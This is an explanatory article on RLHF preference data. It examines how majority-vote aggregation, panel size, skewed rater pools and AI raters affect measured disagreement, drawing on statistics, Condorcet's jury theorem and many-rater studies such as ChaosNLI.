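# Does adding more raters reduce disagreement in preference data, or hide it?

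## What is preference data, and what counts as disagreement in it?

Preference data are records of which answer people judged better when they compared two or more answers from an AI model. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and they learn to reproduce its patterns, including bad ones. Nobody knows how to write a program that measures whether an answer is helpful or tactful, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer. Developers collect these preferences so they can train the model on them.

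The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a second model (the reward model) to them, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. Raters, called "annotators" in many papers, are the people who judge, and an item is what they judge, usually a prompt with two candidate responses.

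Raters often disagree, but the standard pipeline keeps only one verdict per item. Following a single item through the pipeline is the easiest way to see what happens to the disagreement.

### One item, from prompt to trained model

In one item from MultiPref, a public dataset, a user asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. One response takes 356 words to list factors to weigh, starting with style. The other says in 53 words that it comes down to personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this item as an example of raters disagreeing over length. Four raters judge each MultiPref item. They pick a response or declare a tie, and if they pick one, they mark whether it is significantly or slightly better. Suppose three of the four prefer the short answer and one prefers the long one.

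Aggregation is the use of any rule that turns several raters' labels, such as the four here, into one training signal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats it as a separate step between the raters' work and the training of the reward model. Standard practice, according to Zhang and colleagues, is a majority vote, which yields a single label. A developer could instead train on the shares, here 75% and 25%, which are called a soft label. Under majority vote, the necklace item becomes one row containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this triple as the usual form of a preference dataset. The row is the same whether the vote was three to one or unanimous.

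Some information can be lost even before that. In some early RLHF work, raters scored each pair on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Lambert notes that the researchers reduced each rating to a binary choice before training the reward model.

The reward model is typically a language model with its output changed, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model:

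P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two responses and e is about 2.718. The further A's score is above B's, the closer the probability that a judge picks A gets to 100%. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. The three-to-one necklace vote corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 points. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

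Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that fit the recorded choices. For each row, the developer uses the current scores to compute the probability of the recorded choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.29 at 75% and 1.39 at 25%. Training adjusts the reward model in small steps to lower the average penalty.

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each response has one underlying strength and that people's choices are noisy readings of it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that this treats raters as "interchangeable sensors of a single value system". The formula would treat the fourth necklace rater's choice as noise, but she may just like detail.

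In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference rows. Coyne points out that with these methods someone still has to decide who judges, how many judges to use, and what to do when they disagree.

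### What "adding raters" can mean

Adding raters can mean three things. A developer can have more people judge each item, which raises the number of labels per item, K. She can hire more people and spread them over more items, which leaves K unchanged. Or she can change the make-up of the rater pool, the set of people she draws from, for example by recruiting in ten countries instead of one, while keeping the headcount and K the same.

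Adding raters does not necessarily add labels per item. Someone with money for 12,000 labels could put one label on each of 12,000 items, four on each of 3,000, or a hundred on each of 120. Either twenty people or two thousand could carry out the first plan, but the data would show no disagreement in either case, because no two people would have judged the same item. Some public datasets are built this way. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* needed data on split votes, so it could not use collections in which a diverse set of raters each judged a different set of responses.

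MultiPref combines a large pool of raters with a small K. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, reports that the dataset has 10,461 items with four labels each, from a pool of 227 people. Each person gave about 184 labels on average. Two of the four labels on each item come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, so the designers also fixed part of the pool's make-up in advance.

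Preference datasets usually have between one and five labels per item, so MultiPref's four is on the high side. HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, has three to five, with an average of 3.5 according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards*. In an older dataset of Reddit summaries, most comparisons have one label, and the 3,217 pairs with two or more have 7.56 on average. To make MultiPref resemble typical RLHF data, *ResponseRank* used only one of each item's four labels, chosen at random.

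Cost explains much of this. Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs roughly a dollar or more, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. A hundred human labels on each of 10,000 items would cost at least about a million dollars, and most developers would rather spend that on new items.

Even where several people judged each item, outsiders often cannot see the individual judgments. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) observe in *Position* that the major public preference datasets have either one rater per item or one consensus label. HelpSteer2's makers originally released only average scores and removed items with high disagreement, which left about 10,000. Zhang and colleagues worked with all 12,000 pairs and, with the creators' support, released the individual labels for both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Plank (2022) had already urged dataset makers in *The “Problem”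 of Human Label Variation* to publish every rater's label, if only for a small part of the data.

### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure for one item is the vote split p, the share of the pool that would choose response A over response B. If the four necklace raters matched their pool exactly, p for the short answer would be 0.75. But four people are a small sample, so the true p could be quite different.

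Two other measures can be calculated from p. One is the chance that two raters drawn at random disagree. The first can pick A and the second B, or the reverse, so the chance is 2 × p × (1 − p). For the necklace, that is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. The other is entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, which equals −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the pool splits evenly.

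| Vote split p | Chance that two random raters disagree | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 48% | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 1 |

Both columns are highest when raters split evenly, but entropy rises faster at first, reaching almost half its maximum when one rater in ten disagrees with the rest.

For a whole dataset, researchers usually report how often raters agree, corrected for luck. Luck matters because two people flipping coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction for two raters, is

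kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement on its own can be quite misleading, because raters agree on some items by chance. Suppose two raters judge ten items and agree on eight. If each chose A five times, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If each chose A nine times, chance agreement is 82%, and the same eight agreements give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

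*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper in the field, compared the researchers' choices with those of raters from the labelling company Scale AI. The two groups agreed 38% of the time when judging the sentiment of texts and 46% of the time on summaries, where random guessing would have given 25%. After the same correction, those figures are 0.17 and 0.28. The paper reports significant disagreement even among raters who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

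Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters, even when different people judged different items. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose three raters judge three items and return AAA, BBB and AAB. Two of the three pairs of raters disagree on the last item and none disagree on the others, so the average disagreement is 22%. Two labels drawn at random from all nine (five As and four Bs) would differ 56% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.22/0.56, or 0.6. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

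Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version that weights a two-step gap on the rating scale four times as heavily as a one-step gap. Both values are low by the usual standards of data labelling. Whether that indicates a problem depends on the raters' role. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check when raters stand in for the designers' own judgment or supply evidence about a fact. When raters represent the views of a population, there is no reason to expect them to agree, so kappa and alpha are not suitable tests of quality, though they still describe how much people differ.

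How much disagreement a dataset contains also depends on how disagreement is defined. Zhang and colleagues counted an item as diverging when raters disagreed about which response was better, and left out items on which every rater had marked a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of items in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. When they counted only items where each response was rated significantly better by at least one rater, the shares fell to 11% and 15%, making HelpSteer2 the dataset with more disagreement. Ties also need separate handling. Xu and colleagues treat a tie as a rater's indifference between two responses, so four raters who all mark a tie are in full agreement.

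### Why raters differ

None of these measures identifies a cause. The same three-to-one vote can arise in several ways.

- **Error.** A rater misclicks, skims or misreads, and would withdraw the label on a careful second look.
- **An unclear task.** The instructions leave the standard open: Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.
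- **An ambiguous item.** The prompt itself has two sensible readings, as when a user tells a chatbot to pretend to be a database server and one response describes the server while the other starts acting as one.
- **Taste.** Raters understand everything and like different things, such as short answers or long ones.
- **Values.** Raters differ over what a model ought to do, for instance whether it should list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet or reject the idea.

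There is no sharp line between taste and values, and value disagreement in the broad sense includes both. Two raters disagree in this sense when both have understood the item and judged it with care but still differ because they want different things from a response. A minority judgment is a considered judgment of this kind that fewer than half of the raters in the pool hold on an item, even if they have nothing else in common. Plank prefers the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the two views cannot both be valid.

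*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into those in the data, the task and the rater, and stresses that they interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may divide raters by background where a plain one would not. The paper also separates random variation from systematic variation, which follows a pattern a model could learn. Ghafouri and colleagues add the case of a rater who has no preference but answers because the form requires it. Such a label is hard to call a mistake, but it doesn't reflect a view either. How much each cause contributes is an empirical question that a vote count alone cannot settle.

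Whether more raters reduce disagreement is therefore two questions. The first is whether, if a hundred raters judged the necklace item instead of four, about a quarter would still want the long answer and would stand by it on a second look. The second is whether someone reading the data could tell that a quarter of the raters wanted something else after the hundred labels were combined. Under majority vote, the answer to the second question is no regardless of the answer to the first, because seventy-five votes to twenty-five produce the same row as three to one.

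## What do more labels change by arithmetic alone?

Suppose 60% of a rater pool prefers the short answer to the necklace question (A) and 40% prefers the long one (B). Every rater has read both answers carefully and would give the same verdict tomorrow. A developer draws raters from this pool at random. The pool's vote split p stays at 0.6 however many raters she asks, because asking more people doesn't change anyone's mind. But the number she asks, K, affects how accurately she can estimate the split and how much of it remains after she combines the votes.

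She can learn very little about this pool from four raters, because they would vote three to one for A about 35% of the time, tie equally often, and give B a majority 18% of the time.

### Estimating the split

If raters split 60/40, two random raters disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, whatever the panel size K. A bigger panel has more pairs (3 among three people, 4,950 among a hundred), but on average 48% of them still disagree. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a statistical test of whether an AI model can replace one human rater on a panel. The replacement affects only the pairs that include it, which is two of the three pairs on a panel of three but nine of the 45 on a panel of ten. One unusual rater therefore has less effect on the overall rate of disagreement as the panel grows.

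More raters make the estimate of the split more precise. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the sample's share and the pool's share, is √(p(1 − p)/K). For this item it is 28 percentage points with three raters, 10 points with 25 and 5 points with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many raters, so the gains shrink quickly. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found the same pattern in estimates of polarization, the degree to which ratings form separate clusters. The error fell with more raters, but only slightly after about 20 per item, and some variability remained even with very large panels.

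Small panels also make raters appear to agree more than they do. Three raters from the 60/40 pool are unanimous with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28%. The other 72% of panels split two to one. Applied to each panel's shares, the disagreement formula gives 0 for the unanimous panels and 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.44 for the others. The average is 0.32, a third below the pool's true value of 0.48.

The shortfall arises because the formula, applied to a panel's shares, also pairs each rater with herself, and those pairs never disagree. On average, this multiplies the result by 1 − 1/K. Counting only pairs of different people fixes this, and Krippendorff's alpha counts pairs this way. In a two-to-one panel, two of the three pairs disagree, and 72% of panels split this way, so the average disagreement is 0.72 × 2/3 = 0.48. But the correction is right only on average, over many panels. If three raters all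 chose A on one item, the developer can't calculate from their labels whether the pool is unanimous or the panel happened to miss the people who prefer B.

The main problem with small minorities is that a panel may not include any of their members. If 10% of the pool prefers B, a panel of K raters includes none of them with probability 0.9^K, which is 73% for three raters and 12% for 20. The developer needs 29 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, she may have only one dissenting label, and she would need other evidence, such as asking the same person again, to tell whether it was a misclick.

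A dataset with five labels per item will seem more contentious than one with three, even if the items and the rater pool are identical. If the pool splits 60/40 on an item, at least two raters will disagree in 72% of three-person panels and 91% of five-person panels.

### When the votes become one label

So far, more labels have revealed more disagreement, but under majority vote they reveal less. The table shows this for the 60/40 item as K grows. The true chance that two raters disagree is 0.48 in every row.

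| Raters (K) | Standard error of the split | Average disagreement computed from shares | Chance that the majority label is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 points | 0.32 | 65% |
| 5 | 22 points | 0.38 | 68% |
| 25 | 10 points | 0.46 | 85% |
| 101 | 5 points | 0.48 | 98% |

The developer with 101 raters can estimate the split to within about five points. If she keeps only the majority label, that label will almost certainly be A, although 40% of the pool still prefers B.

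A developer who keeps only the majority label from many raters may preserve less of the disagreement than one who buys a single label per item. If a thousand items each have a 60/40 split, then with single labels, about 600 rows will have the more popular response as their label and 400 will have the other. The dataset still reflects the split, though nobody can see it on any one item. With majority labels from 101 raters, about 980 rows will have the more popular response and 20 will have the other.

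The closer the pool of raters is to an even split, the more raters it takes to make the majority label nearly certain. If 51% of the pool prefers A and 49% prefers B, a majority of a randomly drawn panel of 101 will choose A only 58% of the time.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

A well-known argument that this growing certainty is a good thing dates to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet showed that large groups can be much more reliable than their members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. Suppose one of two options is correct, and voters choose independently, each with the same chance, above 50%, of being right. Then the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties), and it approaches 100%.

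Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time, independently, and two more like them join. The new pair can change the outcome only if the first three split two to one. There is a 10.4% chance that the original majority is wrong by one vote and both newcomers are right, which corrects the result. There is a 6.9% chance that the original majority is right by one vote and both newcomers are wrong, which makes the result wrong. The group's accuracy therefore rises by about 3.5 points, from 64.8% to 68.3%. Each further pair also helps because it is more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one.

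The percentages in the table's last column are the same whether 60% is each rater's chance of being right or the share of the pool that prefers A. If the minority labels are mistakes about a fact, outvoting them is the purpose of having several raters, but if they reflect considered preferences, the developer learns only which side is larger.

Not every labelling task has a correct answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places tasks on a scale from observable facts, such as how many times the name "Susan" occurs in a document, to judgments that depend on people's own experience and beliefs, such as whether some language is sexist. A preference item can involve both. If the long necklace answer had said that gold rusts, that claim would be false, but there would still be no correct answer about how much detail a person should like.

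The wording of the question matters too. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, contrast asking British voters whether they "prefer" to remain in the European Union with asking whether membership is "better for the UK". "Prefer" suggests that voters should report what they want, while "better for the UK" seems to ask about a fact. Similarly, some rating forms ask "Which response do you prefer?" and others ask "Which response is more accurate?"

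Defenders of the theorem can reasonably reply that correctness need not be independent of human opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can depend on a standard that a society has constructed, provided the standard exists before the vote. In preference data, a developer's written policy could be that standard. A rater who prefers a response that the policy forbids has then made an error by the policy's standard, and more raters will help to outvote that rater. But this only applies to questions the policy settles, and raters can still disagree about whether it's a good policy.

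Another reply is to treat the majority's real preference as the correct answer that voters are trying to find. A rater can be wrong about her own preference, for instance if she skims a long answer that she would have liked on a proper reading. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that, under plausible conditions, large groups are likely to identify what most of their members really prefer. Majority voting is then a reliable way to find the more popular response, which seems right and fairly describes the 98% in the table. But the minority's preferences still aren't errors, and the "correct" answer can change when the group changes.

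Majority voting also leaves out how strongly raters prefer a response. Suppose 60 raters slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. If a strong preference counts twice as much as a slight one, B wins by 80 to 60, even though most raters prefer A.

The assumption that raters err independently is doubtful even when a correct answer exists. Voters who never speak to each other still share evidence, language and working conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these common causes usually make their errors correlated. Raters of chatbot answers read the same instructions and the same two responses. If a response confidently states a falsehood that is hard to check, many of them will believe it.

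Copying has a similar effect. In a model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. If each voter's own judgment is right 60% of the time, a very large group is almost certain to be right only when the probability of copying is below one in six. Above that level, whenever the leader is wrong, the copiers add enough wrong votes to make the majority wrong.

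Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that Condorcet's two premises, that voters err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, are almost never justified together. Making errors independent requires holding fixed everything the voters share, including any misleading evidence. But where the evidence misleads, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. They therefore assume only that voters are competent more often than not. Larger groups still do better overall under this assumption, but their reliability levels off below 100%. For example, if shared cues point the right way on 90% of factual items and the wrong way on 10%, a huge panel will get about 90% right and give a firm majority to the wrong answer on the rest.

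### What averaging removes

Many datasets use ratings on a scale, which developers combine by taking the mean. The mean can be much more reliable than a single rating. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, repeated an older study in which people scored the similarity of 353 pairs of words. They collected two sets of 13 ratings for each pair. Agreement between the sets was 0.574 when they used one rating per pair from each set, and 0.940 when they used the mean of all 13.

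The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this increase from the reliability r of single ratings:

reliability of a K-rater mean = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

The formula can be applied to MultiPref's kappa of 0.268 because that version of kappa behaves like r. The means of four raters would have a reliability of 0.59 and the means of 25 would reach 0.90, while agreement between any two individual raters would still be 0.268. The formula applies only to means, and Wong and Paritosh know of no counterpart for majority votes on two-way choices. They recommend publishing both the single-rater figure, which describes the labelling process, and the K-rater figure, which describes the data people use. If a developer published only the 0.90, it would be accurate for the means, but readers could easily mistake it for agreement between individual raters.

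A mean can also hide how the ratings are distributed. *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2023) studied scores from 25 raters for how concrete or abstract English words are, on a scale from 1 to 5. A word can have a mean near 3 because all the raters find it half-concrete, or because some find it very concrete and others very abstract. Grouping the individual ratings revealed several distinct patterns of disagreement among words with means near the middle of the scale.

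Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for test scores, explains what happens to each part of a rating. It divides a rating into a sum:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater habit + rater-by-item interaction + momentary noise

The item effect is how much raters in general like this response compared with others. Rater habit is a person's tendency to score everything high or low. The interaction is the part of the score specific to this person and this response, such as a jeweller's particular liking for a 356-word response about necklaces. Momentary noise is the part that would change if the same person rated the response again tomorrow.

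If each item has its own K randomly chosen raters, the variance of the mean rating is

item variance + (habit variance + interaction variance + noise variance) / K

Averaging over more raters leaves the item effect unchanged and shrinks the other three parts (rater habit, rater-item interaction and noise) at the same rate. Losing habit and noise often does no harm. But a disagreement in values over a particular response would be part of the interaction, and averaging shrinks it along with lapses of attention. With one label per rater per item, a researcher can't separate the two, because no rater judges the same item twice.

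*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to data labelling, and its examples show that averaging can preserve errors that raters share. In one example, two raters mark the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression as "unverifiable". They both make this mistake because the claim is ambiguous, so averaging their labels doesn't remove it. In another, a rater without medical knowledge gets a claim about vitamin D wrong every time, but better-informed colleagues could outvote him because they don't share his error.

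Some of the personal part doesn't matter for choosing between responses. A harsh rater who takes a point off both necklace answers still prefers the same one. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by AI models, separates relative error, which changes the order of the responses, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that raise or lower every score.

Differences between raters can account for much of the variation in scores. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well emojis from eight AI systems captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The raters' average scores ranged from 2.86 to 4.35 out of 5. Rater habit accounted for 29.1% of the variance, the interaction between rater and sentence for 22.9%, and residual noise for 32.6%. Differences between sentences accounted for only 7.3%.

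The same study shows why collecting more items can't replace adding more raters. Each rater favoured certain systems across sentences, so averaging over more sentences doesn't remove those preferences. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking of the systems would need 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. The usual test, which treats the three raters as the only people of interest, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample of possible raters, none of the differences was significant. The figure of 27 is rough because it relies on only three people to estimate how much people in general vary, but the finding that more sentences can't make up for too few raters doesn't depend on it.

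*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect on the number of raters (K) needed for significance tests. When the analysis accounted for each rater's behavior across items, the best K for one error measure rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a chatbot-safety dataset, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

Asking the same raters again helps even less, because repetition reduces only momentary noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which AI models judged the safety of responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the interaction between judge and item for another 16.7%. Noise between repeated runs was large on single items but made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall mean, so more repeats would have barely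 reduced that variance.

### More raters from a skewed pool

All of these calculations describe the pool that the raters come from. Suppose the public prefers A by 60 to 40, but the pool contains too many people who like detail, so only 45% of it prefers A. The expected squared error of the developer's estimate, as a measure of the public, has two parts:

(pool share − public share)² + p(1 − p)/K

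Here p is the pool's share, 0.45. Adding raters shrinks the sampling error on the right but not the bias on the left, which is 15 points. The two are equal with 11 raters. Going from 100 raters to 1,000 reduces the typical error only from 15.8 points to 15.1, although the standard error the developer would report falls from 5 points to 1.6.

Adding raters makes the majority label worse. The label is B, the answer the public prefers less, 57% of the time with three raters, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001.

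A dataset can also be skewed if a few people do most of the labeling. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends a large pool of raters to reduce sampling error and a cap on labels per person, so that the data don't mainly reflect a few raters' views. It also recommends that dataset makers publish how they selected and filtered raters, because nobody can work that out from K.

High agreement is no evidence that the pool is representative. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who worked hard to get their raters to classify television violence consistently. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, and few viewers would have agreed with that.

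AI raters are an extreme case, because developers can add them very cheaply and they tend to share the same leanings. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared the votes of 32 models with the spread of human answers on three language tasks. Together, the 32 models recovered the human split about as well as 2.3 to 3.75 human labels per item would have, depending on the task. If the models had been independent draws from the human raters, their squared error would have fallen in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of models. Li, Yu and Li extrapolate that even an unlimited number of similar models would match no more than about four human labels per item.

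## Does disagreement persist when dozens of people judge the same item?

Small panels give only a rough estimate of how a rater pool is split, but several research groups have collected 19 to 100 labels per item, which is enough for a much better one.

The earliest of these studies used natural language inference, a task in which raters read two sentences and judge whether the second follows from the first. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair. Raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", using the middle when the first sentence left the question open. For example, if the first sentence says that a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, "she is outside" is definitely true, while "she has brown hair" belongs in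 the middle.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 people whose ratings agreed unusually poorly with other people's, and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 labels each. They also rescaled each person's ratings so that a habit of using the ends of the slider wouldn't look like disagreement with more cautious raters.

### One cluster of ratings or two

If each pair has one true answer and raters miss it by random amounts, their ratings should form a single bell curve, or Gaussian, around that answer. The curve would be wider for harder pairs. If raters understand the sentences in two different ways, the ratings should form two bell curves.

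To find out which description fits better, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside 10 labels for each pair, then fitted a single Gaussian and a mixture of one or more Gaussians to the rest. They compared the probability each model assigned to the 10 held-out labels. Using held-out labels is important because a mixture can fit almost any set of known ratings by placing a small extra Gaussian over a few outliers. If those outliers were accidents, the extra Gaussian won't help predict new ratings.

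The two models did equally well on most pairs, so a single answer with some scatter around it described those pairs adequately. Where the models differed, the mixture was nearly always better. In about 20% of pairs, a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight, and there were rarely more than two sizeable clusters. Raters split over whether swatting something has to be forceful in one pair, and over whether something must have happened if someone "confesses that" it did in another.

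The 20% figure is only a rough guide to how often people form two camps, because ratings with one peak and a long tail can also fit two Gaussians better than one. But the slider makes it less likely that the second cluster comes from raters who were unsure. Unsure raters could choose a position in between, and if everyone did so there would be one cluster.

### The effect of more context

Raters may disagree because isolated sentences leave out details, which each rater fills in differently. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related word, such as its opposite. Raters judged whether the original supported the altered version. They saw either the two words alone, the two full sentences, or a whole paragraph followed by the altered sentence.

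Raters disagreed more when they had more context. The average variance of their ratings was 0.34 with words alone, 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with a paragraph. In one example, raters who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When raters read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that the text ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group still thought it left the question open.

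Longer texts are more tiring to read, and tired raters make more mistakes, so variance could rise even if everyone understood the sentences the same way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge this problem and call the experiment exploratory. They also measured how much better the mixture predicted unseen ratings than the single Gaussian did. This measure is less vulnerable to fatigue, because random mistakes should widen a bell curve without creating a second one. The mixture's advantage was 0.11 for words, 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs. Fatigue is therefore a poor explanation for the increase from words to sentences, but it could account for much of the extra variance between sentences and paragraphs.

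The experiment doesn't rule out that the right context would help, because the paragraphs were ordinary Wikipedia text that wasn't written to answer the question raters were stuck on.

### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items and called the dataset ChaosNLI. Most of the items came from two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and for these raters chose whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a context. The rest came from αNLI, and for these raters read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events more likely connected them.

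Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't treat low agreement as a sign of careless raters, as is common. They instead screened raters with easy items, on which more than 95% of 50 earlier raters had given the same answer. New raters had to get five of these right before they could start, and about 40% of candidates for the SNLI and MNLI items failed. Those who passed did 10 to 12 training items. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and they removed anyone who fell below 75% on the checks or missed four in a row.

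The screening removed people who misunderstood the task or weren't trying, but the raters who passed still made some accidental mistakes, averaging about 92% on the easy items. So when only a few percent of raters disagree with the majority on an ordinary item, all of them may have done so by mistake.

The new majority label often differed from the old one:

| Source of items | Items | Original labels per item | Majority label changed | Second group of 100 chose the same majority label |
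|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 1,532 | 1 | 10.6% | 97% |
| SNLI | 1,514 | 5, split 3 to 2 | 25.0% | 94% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 5, split 3 to 2 | 31.8% | 86% |

The figures for SNLI and MNLI are high partly because of how Nie and colleagues chose the items. They relabelled only those on which the first five raters had split three to two, where a majority is least secure. The changed labels amount to 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MNLI one. These are minimums, since some labels on the other items might have changed too. For αNLI they relabelled the complete development set, so selection didn't inflate the 10.6%, though each original label came from a single person.

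Some of the three-to-two splits nearly disappeared. In one SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five raters called this definitely correct. Of the hundred later raters, 93 chose "neither" and 7 chose "definitely correct". If the first five had come from a pool with that 93-to-7 split, three of them would have called it correct only about 0.3% of the time. The first result may be a rare accident among 10,000 items, or the first raters may have applied a looser standard than the later ones.

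Other splits remained. Three of five raters thought that a person gliding with a huge parachute was definitely "falling to safety", and the later raters divided 50 to 50. Across the SNLI items, the average entropy was 0.80 bits, about the same as for a three-to-one vote. In a pilot that collected 50 labels on each of 100 SNLI items where the first five raters had all agreed, the average was 0.31 bits, about the same as for a vote of 94 to 6. Unanimity among five raters was therefore a fairly good sign of broad agreement, but a three-to-two vote was a poor guide to how a larger group would divide.

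The last column of the table comes from a replication in which a separate group of raters gave another 100 labels to each of 200 items from each set. Their majority label matched the first group's on 86% to 97% of items, although on the MNLI sample it matched the original label only 66% of the time. The mismatches between the two groups are unsurprising, because two groups of 100 can easily have different majorities on an item that splits raters almost evenly.

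The full vote splits were also very similar in the two groups. Nie and colleagues measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, and found an average between 0.04 and 0.07. Two random groups of 100 from the same evenly split pool would be about 0.04 apart with two options and 0.06 with three, so sampling alone could explain nearly all of the gap.

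The replication is strong evidence that these splits would appear whichever hundred people from the rater pool took part. It is weaker evidence that individuals hold opposing views. If every rater found the parachute item a toss-up and picked an answer at random, a second group would also split about 50 to 50, and so would the first group if it answered again. Unsure raters were instructed to choose the best category anyway, so some of the lasting splits may come from raters all being unsure.

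### Adding raters one at a time

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, tracked how disagreement changes as a panel grows. Their raters scored pairs of Chinese sentences from 0 to 5 for similarity in meaning. All were trained, and the first four were professionals with a background in linguistics, so inattention should have been less of a problem than with crowdworkers.

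The first four people rated nearly 15,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues called a pair contentious if the standard deviation of its four scores was above 0.5, which was true of about 40%. They then had 15 more people rate 100 contentious and 100 uncontroversial pairs. As the panel grew from 4 to 19, the average standard deviation on the uncontroversial pairs rose to about 0.3 and levelled off. On the contentious pairs it fell at first but stayed between 0.6 and 1.0. The average score took about 15 raters to stabilize on contentious pairs, but only four on uncontroversial ones.

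After this trial, 15 new raters scored all 6,051 contentious pairs. The standard deviation of their scores averaged 0.42, compared with 0.76 among the first four raters. Some of this fall was inevitable, because pairs counted as contentious only when the first four scores were far apart, and in some cases that happened by chance and would not recur with a new group. Even so, for 87% of these pairs, the new raters' scores varied more than the average for uncontroversial pairs.

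Wang and colleagues also repeated Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's comparison of a single Gaussian with a mixture of several. The mixture fitted better for 83% of the contentious pairs in their test set, but only 11.3% had a second cluster with at least a fifth of the weight. Lasting disagreement was usually a wide spread of scores around one centre, and much less often a clear division into camps.

### Judgments of safety

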